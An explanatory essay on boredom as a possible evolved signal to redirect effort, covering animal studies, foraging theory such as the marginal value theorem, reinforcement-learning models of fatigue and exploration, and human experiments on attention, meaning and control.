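# Boredom as an evolved signal to redirect effort, in animals and artificial agents

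## The claim and the terms it uses

Boredom is the unpleasant feeling of wanting to be engaged in something and failing to be. People feel it in queues, on long drives and during repetitive work, and some biologists suspect that many other animals have a version of it. In *Bestial boredom*, Burn describes a farmed pig with nothing to chew, which sits and stares, stands about for a while, then suddenly chews a penmate's tail. Many psychologists and biologists think a feeling like this is useful because it moves an animal from an activity that no longer benefits it towards something better, such as food, a mate or new territory. On this view, the restless pig chews its penmate's tail because a bare pen offers nothing better to move on to.

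The functional account explains boredom by what it does, which is to prompt a change of activity. Bench and Lench (2013), in *On the Function of Boredom*, argue that boredom motivates people to take up a new goal once the current one has stopped being beneficial. The philosopher Elpidorou (2014), in *The bright side of boredom*, argues that boredom both alerts people that their present activity doesn't match their wishes and pushes them towards another. He thinks that without boredom, people would stay stuck in unfulfilling situations.

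We don't yet know whether the pig is bored. A test for boredom requires knowing which sights, sounds and smells pigs like or dislike, and Hintze, Heigl and Winckler (2024) were still working this out in *Towards a task to assess boredom-like states in pigs*. They had to reclassify five of their twelve stimuli. *Is boredom an animal welfare concern?* argues that if animals can feel fear and frustration, there is little reason to rule out boredom. That seems right, but it is only a reason to consider the possibility.

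### The feeling and the tendency

State boredom is the passing feeling of being bored, which *The Unengaged Mind* (Eastwood, Frischen and colleagues, 2012) defines as "the aversive experience of wanting, but being unable, to engage in satisfying activity". The fuller definition requires that the person cannot engage attention with the thoughts or surroundings needed for a satisfying activity, is preoccupied with that failure, and blames the environment for it.

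Animals can't tell researchers what they attribute their state to, so those who study them use a narrower definition of boredom. Meagher and Mason (2012), in *Environmental Enrichment Reduces Signs of Boredom in Caged Mink*, treat boredom as a negative state caused by under-stimulation, and they look for heightened interest in all kinds of stimuli as a sign of it. Burn adds that monotony keeps a bored animal's arousal, meaning how awake and alert it is, below the level it wants. These definitions exclude boredom with an internal cause, such as an inability to concentrate, though Meagher and Mason accept that people can have this kind.

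Boredom proneness is a person's lasting tendency to be bored often and strongly. Researchers usually measure it with a questionnaire, the Boredom Proneness Scale. Elpidorou insists that the term applies only to people who are actually bored much of the time, even in situations that others find interesting, and not to those who are merely susceptible to boredom.

Confusing state boredom, the passing feeling, with boredom proneness, the tendency to feel it often, can lead to wrong conclusions about whether boredom is useful. Boredom proneness correlates with depression, anxiety, aggression, problem gambling and drug use, whereas a bout of state boredom often ends with a change of scene. *The development of the Metacognitions About Boredom Scale (MABS)* contrasts a view of boredom as an adaptive warning signal with a view of it as a vulnerability. These views may differ partly because they concern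 different things, since a signal can work well in most people and badly in those who get it all the time. Danckert and Elpidorou (2023), in *In search of boredom*, point out that highly boredom-prone people often fail to act on the feeling.

So findings about boredom-prone people are weak evidence about what a single bout of boredom does. Bench and Lench openly rely on them because they had little other evidence. They cite a meta-analysis that drew on 510 articles about the effects of happiness, sadness, anxiety or anger, whereas a similar search for experiments on the effects of boredom found 12.

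### Neighbouring states

Several states other than boredom can leave an animal idle or restless, so researchers can test the functional account only if boredom differs observably from those states.

Apathy is a loss of interest in stimuli of every kind. A bored mink and an apathetic one may both lie about in their cages, but Meagher and Mason predict that when something new appears, even something unpleasant like a puff of air, the bored mink will investigate it more than usual and the apathetic one less. They also distinguish anhedonia, the loss of pleasure typical of depression, which should lower interest in rewards but leave the response to unpleasant things normal. Bench and Lench contrast boredom with apathy in people. Someone who is unhappy in a relationship and sees it as hopeless does nothing about it, while someone who is bored in one tries to change it or looks elsewhere.

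Gurrieri, Gambini and colleagues (2026) note in *Boredom in Psychiatric Disorders* that fatigue commonly motivates rest. Half an hour with nothing to do should therefore help a tired person but make a bored person more bored. Looking sleepy doesn't distinguish the two states, because Burn expects bored animals to grow drowsy between bouts of restlessness, and Elpidorou counts weariness as an essential part of boredom. An experimenter can instead vary a task's monotony while keeping the effort the same, because Burn suggests that boredom results from monotony and exhaustion from effort.

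Frustration needs a goal and something in the way of it. Traffic frustrates a driver who is late for a meeting. In Bench and Lench's account, the anger fades into boredom as the jam drags on, and the driver stares at a roadside wreck for lack of anything else to do. Observers can tell the two states apart by what relieves them. An animal that lacks a nest should settle when it gets one and gain little from a toy, while a bored animal should respond to the toy or to almost anything new. The two states often occur together. In *The state of boredom*, van Hooft and van Hooff (2018) found in a survey of 443 people and an experiment with 120 that boredom went with more frustration when people had little say over their task. A caged animal has very little say over anything, so it is probably often both bored and frustrated.

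Satiety is having had enough of one particular thing. Burn describes an experiment in which rats ate only their preferred food for three days and then, when given a choice, picked a food they normally liked less, even one they had come to associate with sickness. She takes this to mean that monotony becomes unpleasant over time, even when it starts out pleasant. Perhaps it does, but rats that were only sated with one food might do much the same. Offering something other than food would test this. Satiety with a food would not explain why, in older work that Burn also cites, rats in darkness pressed a lever for flashes of light more and more the longer the darkness lasted, even though rats normally avoid bright light.

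Curiosity is the hardest state to separate from boredom. Seiler and Dan (2024), in *Boredom and curiosity*, compare boredom to hunger and curiosity to appetite: boredom drives an animal away from a place that offers little information, and curiosity draws it towards a particular source of information. A bored animal should therefore try to leave even with nothing particular in view. But in their example, a patient in a waiting room leafs through a magazine after seeing an intriguing headline, and an observer cannot tell whether the patient is bored or curious. The patient could say, because bored people feel bad and find that time passes slowly, while curious people feel good and find that it passes quickly. Seiler and Dan therefore want researchers to check behavioural tests against people's own reports before using them on animals.

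None of these distinctions is very firm. Gurrieri and colleagues note that boredom overlaps heavily with apathy, anhedonia and depression, and that the evidence for treating them as separate comes largely from questionnaires that people answer once.

### What staying costs, and what evolved

Exploitation is using an option that an animal already knows is rewarding. Exploration is trying other options to learn how rewarding they are. A foraging animal has to explore to find better bushes, and exploit the ones it has found to get enough to eat.

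The opportunity cost of an activity is the value of the best alternative that the animal gives up by continuing it. Suppose a bird gets 10 seeds a minute from one bush and could get 14 from another, two minutes' flight away. Each minute it feeds at the first bush is a minute it could have spent feeding at the higher rate. If it switches, it misses 20 seeds during the flight and then gains 4 extra seeds a minute, so it makes up the loss after five minutes at the second bush. The bird should therefore switch only if more than seven minutes of daylight remain. The marginal value theorem extends this kind of reasoning to food patches that run down as the animal feeds. A biologist can do these calculations without assuming that the bird feels anything.

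Some theorists think boredom is a feeling that signals a rising opportunity cost. Danckert and Elpidorou object that feelings of effort and fatigue can signal the same thing, so opportunity cost alone cannot distinguish boredom from them.

A trait can have a useful effect without being an adaptation, which is a trait that spread because of its effect on survival or reproduction. Doctors find the sound of a heartbeat useful, but hearts did not spread because of that sound. Boredom could likewise be a by-product, for example of a strong appetite for reward in a nervous system that responds less and less to anything that repeats.

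Biologists commonly use four questions that the ethologist Niko Tinbergen distinguished in 1963 to study any behaviour: what mechanism produces it, how it develops over an individual's life, what it contributes to survival and reproduction, and how it arose in the history of species. Burn asked all four about boredom, with uneven results. On mechanism, she wrote that nobody seemed to have investigated the neural basis even in people. Gurrieri and colleagues can now cite a fair number of brain-imaging studies, but the most consistent finding is greater activity in the default mode network, a set of regions also active in mind wandering and other inward-looking states. On development, Burn noted that teenagers bore easily and that adolescent rodents take more risks and seek more novelty than younger or older ones. On evolutionary history, she predicted that generalist species would be the most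 easily bored, but nobody had made the comparison when she wrote.

### Four claims in one

The simple statement about the pig bundles together four claims:

1. Switching activities at the right moment is useful.
2. Boredom causes the switch.
3. Boredom evolved because it causes such switches.
4. Boredom directs effort to food, mating and territory in particular.

Somebody can accept that switching is useful and deny everything else on the list. The evidence that bears on each claim is different too.

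The evidence that switching is useful comes from mathematical models, simulations and records of what real foragers gain by leaving or staying. None of this evidence concerns feelings. A learning program faces the same problem of dividing its effort between exploitation and exploration, and Danckert and Elpidorou think that studying boredom could help designers of artificial intelligence make learning more efficient.

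Showing that boredom causes switching requires an experiment. A researcher has to make some subjects bored and others not, hold the payoffs of the alternatives fixed, and see who switches. Even then, monotony might cause the feeling and the switch separately, so the researcher also needs a measure of boredom that does not depend on switching. This is manageable with people, because they can report how they feel, but with animals the reasoning can become circular. Meagher and Mason hold that any working measure of boredom in animals has to rest on their motivation to obtain stimulation. But if researchers identify boredom by whether an animal seeks stimulation, they learn nothing new by finding that bored animals seek it. Burn suggests other signs that might avoid this problem, namely yawning, disturbed sleep and a distorted sense of time, though she grants that no single sign is unique to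 boredom.

The claim that boredom evolved to redirect effort is about the past, so present benefits cannot establish it. The relevant evidence would be heritable differences in how easily animals become bored, a link between those differences and the number of surviving offspring, and comparisons across species that account for how closely the species are related. Little of this evidence exists. Burn infers from twin studies of gambling and drunk driving that boredom proneness is probably highly heritable, but those behaviors are at best proxies for it. The harm boredom does in captivity doesn't refute the claim, because any benefit has to appear where the animal can act on the feeling, as Burn says, and a wild animal can usually walk away.

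The part about food, mating and territory looks the weakest, partly because some defenders of the functional account don't tie boredom to particular goals. Bench and Lench argue that boredom favours a change of goal whether the new goal is pleasant or unpleasant, and that what attracts a bored person depends on their current activity. *Boredom is the root of all evil—or is it?* says that current theory treats boredom as an impartial signal for change. According to *A Primer on the Role of Boredom in Self-Controlled Sports and Exercise*, boredom is a signal to do something else, and the situation seems to determine what. Burn does connect boredom to territory and food, but only as a suggestion. She proposes that it could help drive young animals to leave home for new territory, or omnivores to sample new foods when familiar food is plentiful. Bench and Lench mention reproduction once, when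 they remark that unprotected sex with several partners raises the chance of conception as well as of infection.

A direct test would give bored and unbored animals a choice between food, a potential mate, unfamiliar ground and something new but biologically useless, such as a scented candle. If boredom raised interest in the candle as much as in the other options, then it would only motivate an animal to leave its current situation, and the animal would find food, mates or territory only because they happened to be elsewhere.

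## Models of when an animal should stop and look elsewhere

The bird choosing between two bushes had an easy choice because each bush gave seeds at a steady rate. Most food gets scarcer as an animal eats it, so the bird usually has to judge when a bush has become poor enough to leave. That depends on what the rest of the habitat offers.

### Leaving a patch that runs down

In 1976, the ecologist Eric Charnov worked out when an animal should leave one patch of food to look for another. Dunning, in *Meeting the Assumptions of Foraging Models*, describes his marginal value theorem as the most widely studied model of patch choice. In the model, travel time is the time an animal spends crossing the poorer ground between patches.

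Call the travel time T, and let g(t) be the food an animal has collected after t minutes in a patch. Each round of travelling and feeding takes T + t minutes, so the animal's overall rate is

R(t) = g(t) / (T + t)

An animal that stays a moment longer feeds at the patch's current rate, g′(t). Staying raises the animal's overall average rate, R(t), while g′(t) is above it, and lowers it once g′(t) drops below. The average therefore peaks when g′(t) = R(t), so the animal should leave when the patch's current rate has fallen to the average for the whole habitat, including travel time.

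Suppose a patch yields 100t/(t + 4) berries after t minutes, and travel between patches takes T minutes. The current rate is 400/(t + 4)², which starts at 25 berries a minute and falls quickly. It equals the overall rate, including travel time, when t² = 4T, so the best stay is 2√T minutes. If travel takes nine minutes, the animal should stay six minutes and collect 60 berries in each 15-minute round, or 4 a minute. If travel takes one minute, it should stay only two minutes and collect about 33 berries, or about 11 a minute.

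| Minutes in the patch | Berries collected | Berries a minute overall, 9 minutes' travel | Berries a minute overall, 1 minute's travel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 2.0 | 10.0 |
| 2 | 33 | 3.0 | **11.1** |
| 4 | 50 | 3.8 | 10.0 |
| 6 | 60 | **4.0** | 8.6 |
| 9 | 69 | 3.8 | 6.9 |
| 12 | 75 | 3.6 | 5.8 |

With the long journey, an animal that leaves at any point between four and nine minutes loses less than 4% of the best possible feeding rate. Natural selection would only weakly favor one leaving time over another in that range, so a crude signal to leave might do almost as well as an exact one. An animal loses more if it mistakes one habitat for another. If it stays six minutes when the next patch is a minute away, it gives up nearly a quarter of the food it could have gotten.

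If boredom is what prompts animals to leave, it should come sooner where alternatives are near. In the example, the patch is the same in both habitats, but the animal should get bored after two minutes where alternatives are near and after six where they are far. This prediction has some support in people. Danckert and Elpidorou report that people were more bored in a room full of things they were forbidden to touch than in an empty one.

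If boredom followed the theorem exactly, an animal would be least bored in a sealed cage, which is an awkward prediction. The longer it takes to reach another patch, the longer an animal should stay in its current one, and an animal that can never leave has no better average to compare its patch with. A defender of the functional account could reply that the animal compares its present rate with an average it remembers, or one its species evolved to expect, and that captivity doesn't lower this average. That seems biologically plausible to me, but it is an addition to the theorem.

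 A test would be to raise animals in rich and poor surroundings and see which of them find the same cage harder to bear.

*Optimal foraging* (Pyke, Pulliam and Charnov, 1977) concluded that the available data supported these simple models reasonably well, but that the models would need much modification, especially for animals pursuing something more complicated than energy. Some of the support for foraging theory in general is also weaker than it sounds. According to *Putting ecology back into optimal foraging theory*, researchers most often test the prediction that foragers prefer the most profitable prey, and it would be surprising if foragers didn't.

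The basic patch model also assumes that an animal cannot look for new patches while it feeds, and that it meets patches at random at a fixed rate. Nolting, Hinkelman and Brassil, in *A Spatially Explicit Analogue of Charnov's Marginal Value Theorem*, note that the theorem does not explicitly model where patches are. They still consider it a useful benchmark, because an animal that departs from it must be responding to something else. A bird that leaves a good bush early may have seen a hawk, or it may be leaving to find out what is in the next valley, a motive the theorem does not include.

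### Paying to find out

The theorem assumes the animal already knows the average for its habitat. An animal that doesn't know this average has to spend time learning it, and gathers less food in the meantime.

Suppose a known task gives a reward of 0.5 per turn. An untried task gives either 0.1 or 0.6 per turn, with equal chance, and a single try reveals which. Trying it can be worthwhile even though its average reward is only 0.35, because the agent can keep doing it if the reward is 0.6 and return to the known task if it is 0.1.

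With n turns left, staying with the known task earns 0.5n. Trying the new one earns 0.35 on the first turn. On each of the remaining n − 1 turns the agent then earns either 0.6 or 0.5, which averages 0.55. Trying is better when

0.35 + 0.55(n − 1) > 0.5n

which is true only when n is greater than 4. With exactly four turns left the two choices are equal. With 20 turns left, trying earns 10.8 on average and staying earns 10.

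By exploring, the agent gives up 0.15 now for an average gain of 0.05 on every later turn. The total gain grows with the number of turns left, so a young animal should explore more than an old one, other things being equal.

In this example, however, the agent has no reason to wait. The value of trying the new task is highest on the first turn and shrinks as the turns run out, so an agent that is going to try it should do so at once. Boredom, by contrast, usually builds up the longer a person stays at something. To explain that, a model needs something that changes with time, such as the shrinking food supply in the berry patch. Boredom with a task whose reward stays the same all day needs a different explanation.

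### Effort as a felt cost

In *An opportunity cost model of subjective effort and task performance*, Kurzban, Duckworth and colleagues (2013) ask why concentrating feels unpleasant and why people get worse at a task as they go on. They propose that the mental machinery for holding a plan in mind or resisting distraction can serve only a few tasks at a time, so using it for one task has the opportunity cost of not using it for the next-best one. In their model, the brain weighs this cost against the benefits of continuing, and the person feels the result as effort. That feeling motivates the person to put less of the machinery into the task, and performance drops. The model is an alternative to an older explanation, that mental work uses up some physical resource.

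The older explanation depends on a resource that is hard to identify. Glucose was the usual candidate, but vision is among the brain's largest users of glucose, so if glucose were the resource, recognising faces should tire people more than long multiplication. The newer model implies that a large enough reward should restore performance, because the reward changes the balance of costs and benefits without refilling anything.

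*Kurzban et al. on opportunity cost models of mental fatigue*, a summary on a discussion forum, extends the model to boredom.

According to this summary, a task should feel more boring when a more rewarding activity is available, and when the task uses mental resources that the other activity also needs. Proofreading would then be more boring with a good novel on the desk.

Danckert and Elpidorou object that people often have to carry on when opportunity costs are high, such as when filling in a tax return. This seems weak, because a signal can be accurate even when a person has good reason to override it, and Kurzban and colleagues let other costs and benefits affect the decision too. Their objection about boredom-prone people is harder to answer. Suppose an animal in the sparse berry habitat wrongly believes that the average is 11 berries a minute. It will leave every patch after two minutes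 instead of six and collect 3 berries a minute instead of 4. A mistaken sense of opportunity cost should therefore produce restless people who keep switching. This can explain why boredom-prone people, as Danckert describes them in *Boredom*, fail to stay focused on activities they start, but not why they also fail to start new ones.

The model holds that the brain's internal cost signals represent opportunity costs, which Otto and Daw (2019) called a key but untested proposal. To test it, researchers need to know which alternatives count and how their value changes over time.

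### Fatigue as the value of thinking

Agrawal, Mattar and colleagues (2021) try to supply both in *The Temporal Dynamics of Opportunity Costs*, where they also make the case against glucose given above. An agent can give up reward now to choose better later, either by stopping to think over what it already knows or by finding out something new. They propose that fatigue reflects the value of thinking and boredom reflects the value of exploring.

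Their model uses reinforcement learning, a branch of computer science about agents that learn from reward by trial and error. The agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the total future reward it can expect if it takes action a in situation s. Later rewards count for less, by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. After each step the agent corrects its estimate:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)]

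Here r is the reward the agent has just received, s′ is the situation it has reached, and α sets the size of its correction. The term in brackets is the prediction error, the difference between what the agent now expects and what it expected before.

An agent can make the same correction by going over remembered steps instead of taking new ones. Rats may do something like this. When a rat stands still or sleeps, cells in its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation, fire in sequences that match routes through its surroundings, a pattern neuroscientists call replay. Replay rarely happens while the rat is running, so the rat has to choose between replaying and moving.

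Earlier work by Mattar and Daw gave the value of one replayed step as

EVB = Gain × Need

Gain is how much better the agent would choose in the replayed situation after the correction. Need is how often it expects to be in that situation again, with later visits discounted. Agrawal and colleagues add the cost of the delay:

EVB with cost = γ^τ × EVB − (1 − γ^τ) × V

V is the reward the agent expects if it starts acting at once, and τ is the time a replayed step takes relative to a real one. If the result is positive, the agent should stop and replay. The paper identifies this condition with fatigue. If the result is negative, the agent should act.

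Replay is fast, so it usually delays reward only slightly. Agrawal and colleagues estimate τ at 0.04, because replay in rats covers about 1,000 centimetres of track a second and a running rat covers about 40. With a discount factor of 0.9 and V equal to 1, a replayed step is worthwhile if it adds more than about 0.004 to future reward. If replay were as slow as running, it would have to add more than 0.11.

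In one simulation, an agent looked for a reward in a small maze. On the first run it replayed nothing, because it didn't yet know where the reward was. It then replayed a great deal, because it knew the layout but not yet the best action at each point. Eventually its estimates became good enough that replay was no longer worth the delay, and it ran the maze without stopping. In an easier maze it replayed much less. This fits the everyday observation that hard tasks are more tiring than easy ones, and that a skill becomes less tiring once mastered.

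The model could also explain why rest helps. In an experiment by Helton and Russell, people did a long task that required constant attention, with an interruption in the middle. Those who rested during the interruption did best afterwards, and those who did another task did better the less it resembled the original. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that a similar task blocks replay by using the same parts of the mind. But resting would also help if the brain were refilling a store of some resource, and they acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether fatigue signals the value of replay. They propose disrupting replay-like processes in people with magnetic or electrical stimulation to see whether this changes how tired they feel and how much they want to rest.

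### Boredom as the value of exploring

For boredom, Agrawal and colleagues add the value of information, or VOI, to the ordinary estimate of reward:

Q_VOI(s, a) = Q(s, a) + VOI(s, a)

The agent should do whichever task has the highest total value. On this account, an agent is bored when another task would have a higher total than its present one. This can happen because the present task yields little reward, because the agent has nothing left to learn from it, or because the alternatives have become more promising.

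The value of information has the same structure as the value of replay:

VOI = Gain × Need

Gain is now the average improvement in the agent's later choices after it tries an option, and Need is the discounted number of later turns on which it can use what it learned. In the four-turn example, the gain is 0.05, because half the time the agent finds that the new task yields 0.1 more and half the time it goes back to the old one. The agent gives up 0.15 to try the new task, so trying is worthwhile only if the need exceeds 3. An agent with no fixed end and a discount factor of γ has a need of γ/(1 − γ), so it should try the new task if γ is above 0.75.

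Agrawal and colleagues simulated a choice between two options to show how boredom could build up. The steady option always gives a reward of 1. The changing option's reward starts at 0 and moves up or down by 1 each turn, with equal chance, whether or not the agent is watching. At first, the agent always chooses the steady option.

The changing option's expected payoff stays at 0, but the range of payoffs it might have reached widens over time. After two turns, there is a 1 in 4 chance that it yields 2. After ten, there is a 38% chance that it yields more than the steady option, and it may yield much more. An agent that looks can stay if it finds a better payoff, and loses only one turn if it finds a worse one. The average gain per later turn from looking rises from 0.25 after two turns to 0.44 after four and 0.85 after ten. Looking lowers that turn's payoff by 1 on average, so after two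 turns away it is worthwhile only if more than four later turns remain, while after ten turns away two are enough.

In the simulation, the total value of the changing option rises with the agent's uncertainty about it, until it exceeds the value of the steady option. The agent then tries the changing option and either stays with it or returns to the steady one. If it returns, its uncertainty about the changing option starts to build again. This gives a reason for boredom to grow during a task whose reward stays the same all day.

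The explanation depends on the alternatives changing while the agent isn't looking. That is a reasonable assumption for an animal, since fruit ripens and rivals move away. It is less obviously right for someone copying out references in a laboratory, who becomes bored within minutes, though the world outside has hardly changed. Agrawal and colleagues' second explanation for such cases is that the person has nothing more to learn from the task. But their simulation doesn't show this happening, because there is nothing to learn from its steady option even at the start.

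The same account covers tasks that are too hard. A task with random results teaches as little as one with obvious results, so both should be boring. Tasks that offer high rewards and still have something to teach should be absorbing. These predictions match what people report, but the model does not explain why a person values one task more than another. Agrawal and colleagues accept that reinforcement learning usually takes such values as given. If a researcher can tell that a task has low value only by seeing that it bores people, the model does not explain why it bores them.

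They also simulated games of different lengths, and the agent chose the uncertain option more often in longer games, as people did in an experiment by Wilson and colleagues. If boredom tracks the value of exploring, it should fade towards the end of a task, when there is little time left to use anything new. This prediction may be wrong, since boredom doesn't always seem to fade in the last ten minutes of a long lecture. Perhaps the relevant horizon is the rest of the day and not the rest of the lecture, but then the model needs a way to determine which horizon a person is using.

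Calculating the exact value of information is impractical in most situations, so a brain would need a short cut. One that computer scientists use is

VOI = √(2 ln n / nᵢ)

where n is the total number of turns so far and nᵢ is the number on which the agent chose option i. After 100 turns, an option that the agent has tried 90 times gets a bonus of 0.32, and one it has tried 10 times gets 0.96. The agent will therefore choose the neglected option unless its estimated payoff is at least 0.64 lower. Such a rule needs only two counts and no picture of how the world changes.

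### Where fatigue and boredom run together

The boredom and fatigue halves of the model make different predictions about easy and hard work. In an experiment by Blain and colleagues, people did either easy or hard memory and switching tasks for six hours. The hard-task group increasingly chose small rewards soon over larger ones later, but the easy-task group did not. Agrawal and colleagues take this as a sign of fatigue, because boredom should have affected the easy-task group more. They predict that the easy-task group would explore more if given a choice between uncertain options afterwards.

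A study by Milyavskaya and colleagues fits less well, because a boring task made people report more fatigue than an effortful one did. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the rating scale may have misled people, or that bored people tired themselves out by letting their minds wander. Either could be true, but Agrawal and colleagues thought of both after seeing the result.

Their own final simulation also blurs the line. An agent runs through a T-shaped maze with a different reward at each end, and the rewards are reshuffled every five runs. It gives each end a bonus for uncertainty:

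VOI(s) = U₀ × (1 − e^(−kN))

N is the number of runs since the agent last visited that end, U₀ is the largest possible bonus, and k sets how fast the bonus recovers after a visit. Five runs after a visit, the bonus has recovered to 22% of its maximum if k is 0.05, and to 92% if k is 0.5. The agent uses replay to plan how to reach the uncertain end. Its replay rises and falls in cycles for as long as the simulation lasts, even though it knows the maze thoroughly. Agrawal and colleagues say it is unclear whether to call this fatigue or boredom, and suggest it might correspond to mind wandering.

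The agent collected the most reward when k was moderate. If the bonus recovers too slowly, the agent stays at an end that no longer gives rewards, and if it recovers too fast, the agent leaves to check elsewhere when nothing has changed. So even if a tendency to become bored is useful, more of it is not always better, and the best amount depends on how quickly the surroundings change.

### The dark room

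Agrawal and colleagues' agent seeks information because information brings reward. Predictive coding starts instead from the idea that the brain constantly predicts what the senses will deliver and uses the errors to correct itself. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and others have extended this into a theory of action in which an animal behaves in ways that keep its surprise low over time. The surprise of an event, measured in bits, is −log₂ p, where p is the probability the animal's internal model gives the event. An event with a probability of one half has a surprise of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1 in 100 has a surprise of 6.6.

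An animal that wanted only to avoid surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since such a room is about as predictable as surroundings can be. Critics call this the dark room problem. Real animals seem to behave quite differently. For instance, rats sitting in the dark pressed a lever for flashes of light.

Boredom solves the problem only if the theory can explain where boredom comes from. An animal will leave if it finds it unpleasant when its predictions stay right for too long. But this gives the animal a second drive that opposes its drive to avoid surprise, so avoiding surprise is not all it is doing. If the theory can't explain the second drive, calling it "boredom" only labels the animal's behavior without explaining it.

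Friston and his colleagues reply that surprise depends on what kind of animal is in the room. Evolution has given each species a model of the life it normally leads, and for most species that life includes food and company. Suppose an animal's model gives a probability of 0.95 to being fed and 0.05 to starving. Being fed then carries 0.07 bits of surprise and starving carries 4.3. An animal that stays in the predictable room will soon be starving, so staying leads to more surprise than going out to look for food.

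This account works for hunger, but it treats what most people would call a desire as an expectation, and a theorist can account for almost any behaviour by choosing the right expectations. It also doesn't explain why a well-fed animal would leave, unless the animal's model includes an expectation of variety, which assumes what boredom was supposed to explain.

A better reply is that an animal should reduce the surprise it expects in future, including surprise from things it doesn't yet know about. A fed animal in a dark room can't tell whether a predator is outside or where its next meal will come from, so it has reason to go and look. This brings the theory close to Agrawal and colleagues' model, in which uncertainty about neglected options grows until it is worth resolving, but it also has the same gap. Under the theory, an animal certain of food and safety for life would have no reason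 to leave, yet captive animals fairly close to that condition still seem to want stimulation.

Another possibility is that an animal should look elsewhere when its prediction errors stop falling, however large or small they are. This idea, known as learning progress, has been developed mostly in machines. An agent following this rule would leave both a dark room and a television showing random static, because neither offers anything to learn. Agrawal and colleagues cite an experiment by Geana and colleagues in which people doing a number-guessing task were more bored when their prediction errors were changing less. This is a correlation, but it fits learning progress better than it fits a simple wish to avoid surprise.

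### Calculation without feeling

All of these models describe what an agent should do, and some describe quantities it would have to track, but none shows that a feeling does the tracking. In the berry example, the animal should leave when the patch's yield drops to one berry every 15 seconds in the sparse habitat, or about one every five seconds in the dense one. A bird with a simple timer could follow the theorem closely by leaving whenever the gap between berries reached the right length, without comparing anything or being bored.

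Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that they assume feelings of boredom and fatigue reflect the quantities in their equations, and they note that people's reports may not be a reliable guide to the underlying process. This caveat protects the model when it doesn't match people's reports, since the reports could be wrong, but it also makes a match weaker evidence for the model.

Evidence from the brain could show that a signal tracks the value of exploring, but it would not settle whether that signal is a feeling. Kane and colleagues raised the steady level of noradrenaline, a chemical messenger involved in arousal, in rodents that were foraging in patches, and the animals explored more. Agrawal and colleagues suggest that the brain may use noradrenaline to represent the value of information. The rodents may have felt bored, alert or nothing in particular when the level rose, and their foraging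 would look the same in each case.

The difficulty of the calculations also does not show that a feeling is necessary. A brain cannot work out the value of every option, as an agent with unlimited computing power could, so it makes sense that animals rely on methods that need less computation. But the bonus based on two counts is one such method, and a few lines of code can produce it. Even Kurzban and colleagues, who give feeling a central place, describe effort as the felt output of a calculation, which means that the brain has done the calculation before the person feels anything. The feeling might add the push to act on the result.

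## What makes people bored

Psychologists have suggested that people get bored when they can't keep their attention on what they are doing, when it seems pointless, when they could be doing something better, or when they are less absorbed than they want to be. These suggestions overlap, since a pointless task is hard to attend to and makes most other things look better. But they lead to different predictions about some cases, such as a task that is far too hard, or a dull room with nothing else to do.

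### Failing to pay attention

Eastwood and colleagues' definition of state boredom, given earlier, rests on a failure to engage attention. In a chapter, Danckert, Eastwood and others distinguish being mentally occupied from making an effort. Someone daydreaming about what they would do with a lottery win is mentally occupied without making an effort, and isn't bored.

Poor attention could be a result of boredom as well as a cause. Danckert and Elpidorou describe an experiment by Hunter and Eastwood in which people did a task that required sustained attention and rated how bored they were. Their boredom at the start was unrelated to their early mistakes. After the first block of trials, people who had made more mistakes were more bored, as the theory predicts. But in later blocks, people who were more bored then made more mistakes. Poor attention and boredom seem to increase each other, so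 a correlation between them does little to show which came first.

Danckert and Elpidorou also point out that people can be bored while paying attention. Operating a military drone requires sustained attention, and operators reportedly find it boring. A defender of the attention theory could reply that the operators' attention is not adequately engaged, but would then need to define adequate engagement.

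### Attention and meaning

*Boring thoughts and bored minds* (Westgate and Wilson, 2018) proposes that boredom has two causes. One is a mismatch between a task's demands and the mental resources a person has available, which makes it hard to pay attention. The other is a mismatch between the task and the person's goals, which makes the task feel meaningless. Either is enough, so a student can be bored by a lecture that matters to them but they cannot follow, or by a puzzle they understand but don't care about.

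Westgate and Wilson combined 14 studies in which 1,364 people did tasks ranging from simulated air-traffic control to trying to think for pleasure. People were most bored when they had trouble concentrating and saw little meaning in the activity. The two ratings were only weakly related, and each predicted boredom independently of the other. These results match the theory's predictions, but people rated everything themselves, and someone who was bored may decide afterwards that the activity was pointless.

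Experiments avoid some of this problem. Westgate and Wilson offered or withheld a donation to charity for doing a mundane task, and people found the task more boring when it felt less meaningful. The donation did not change what people saw or did, so boredom cannot depend only on how monotonous a task is. The result is also consistent with the opportunity-cost model, because a donation makes it more worthwhile to continue. Westgate (2018) reports in *Why Boredom is Interesting* that interfering with meaning and with attention each produced boredom separately.

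### Too easy and too hard

Westgate and Wilson tested the part of the theory about attention by having people do a simulated air-traffic-control task for ten minutes. They chose a version that some people would find easy and others hard. Afterwards, people rated its difficulty from 1 (too easy) to 9 (too hard), with 5 being just right, and rated their boredom and frustration on similar scales.

People who found the task too easy or too hard were more bored than those who found it about right, while frustration rose with difficulty. The results were similar when the experimenters varied the difficulty themselves, which makes it less likely that bored people were just describing the task differently. People who found the task too easy were bored but not very frustrated, which suggests that people were not using "bored" as a general word for feeling bad.

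Struk, Scholer and Danckert (2021), in *Perceptions of Control Influence Feelings of Boredom*, looked for the same pattern in rock, paper, scissors. They told 194 students that a computer opponent was following a strategy they could discover and beat. The computer actually let 98 of them win every round and made the other 96 lose every round. Each student played 20 rounds and then answered questions on a scale of 0 to 100.

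In a second experiment, 82 students played 80 rounds. This time the computer played at random, so everybody won about a third of the rounds. The experimenters told 43 of the students that the computer had a strategy they could exploit, and told the other 39 that it played at random.

| Average rating out of 100 | Always won | Always lost | Told there was a strategy | Told play was random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
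| Bored | 54 | 40 | 28 | 43 |
| In control | 78 | 19 | 30 | 23 |
| Frustrated | 8 | 47 | 37 | 21 |
| Challenged | 4 | 54 | 41 | 16 |
| Cared about winning | 48 | 48 | 52 | 37 |

The students who always won were more bored than those who always lost. Struk and colleagues nonetheless conclude that boredom is high when people feel they have either a lot of control or very little. They base this on each student's own rating of control, because ratings varied widely within both groups. A curve fitted the relationship between these ratings and boredom better than a straight line did.

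The evidence for the low-control end of that curve is weak. Among the students who always lost, those who felt less control were slightly more bored, but the correlation was −0.18 and could easily be due to chance. The fitted curve looks more like a J than a U, with a much bigger rise at the high-control end, and it explains about 9% of the variation in boredom. The curve was even weaker in the second experiment, and it was no longer statistically significant once the analysis adjusted for how much students cared about winning.

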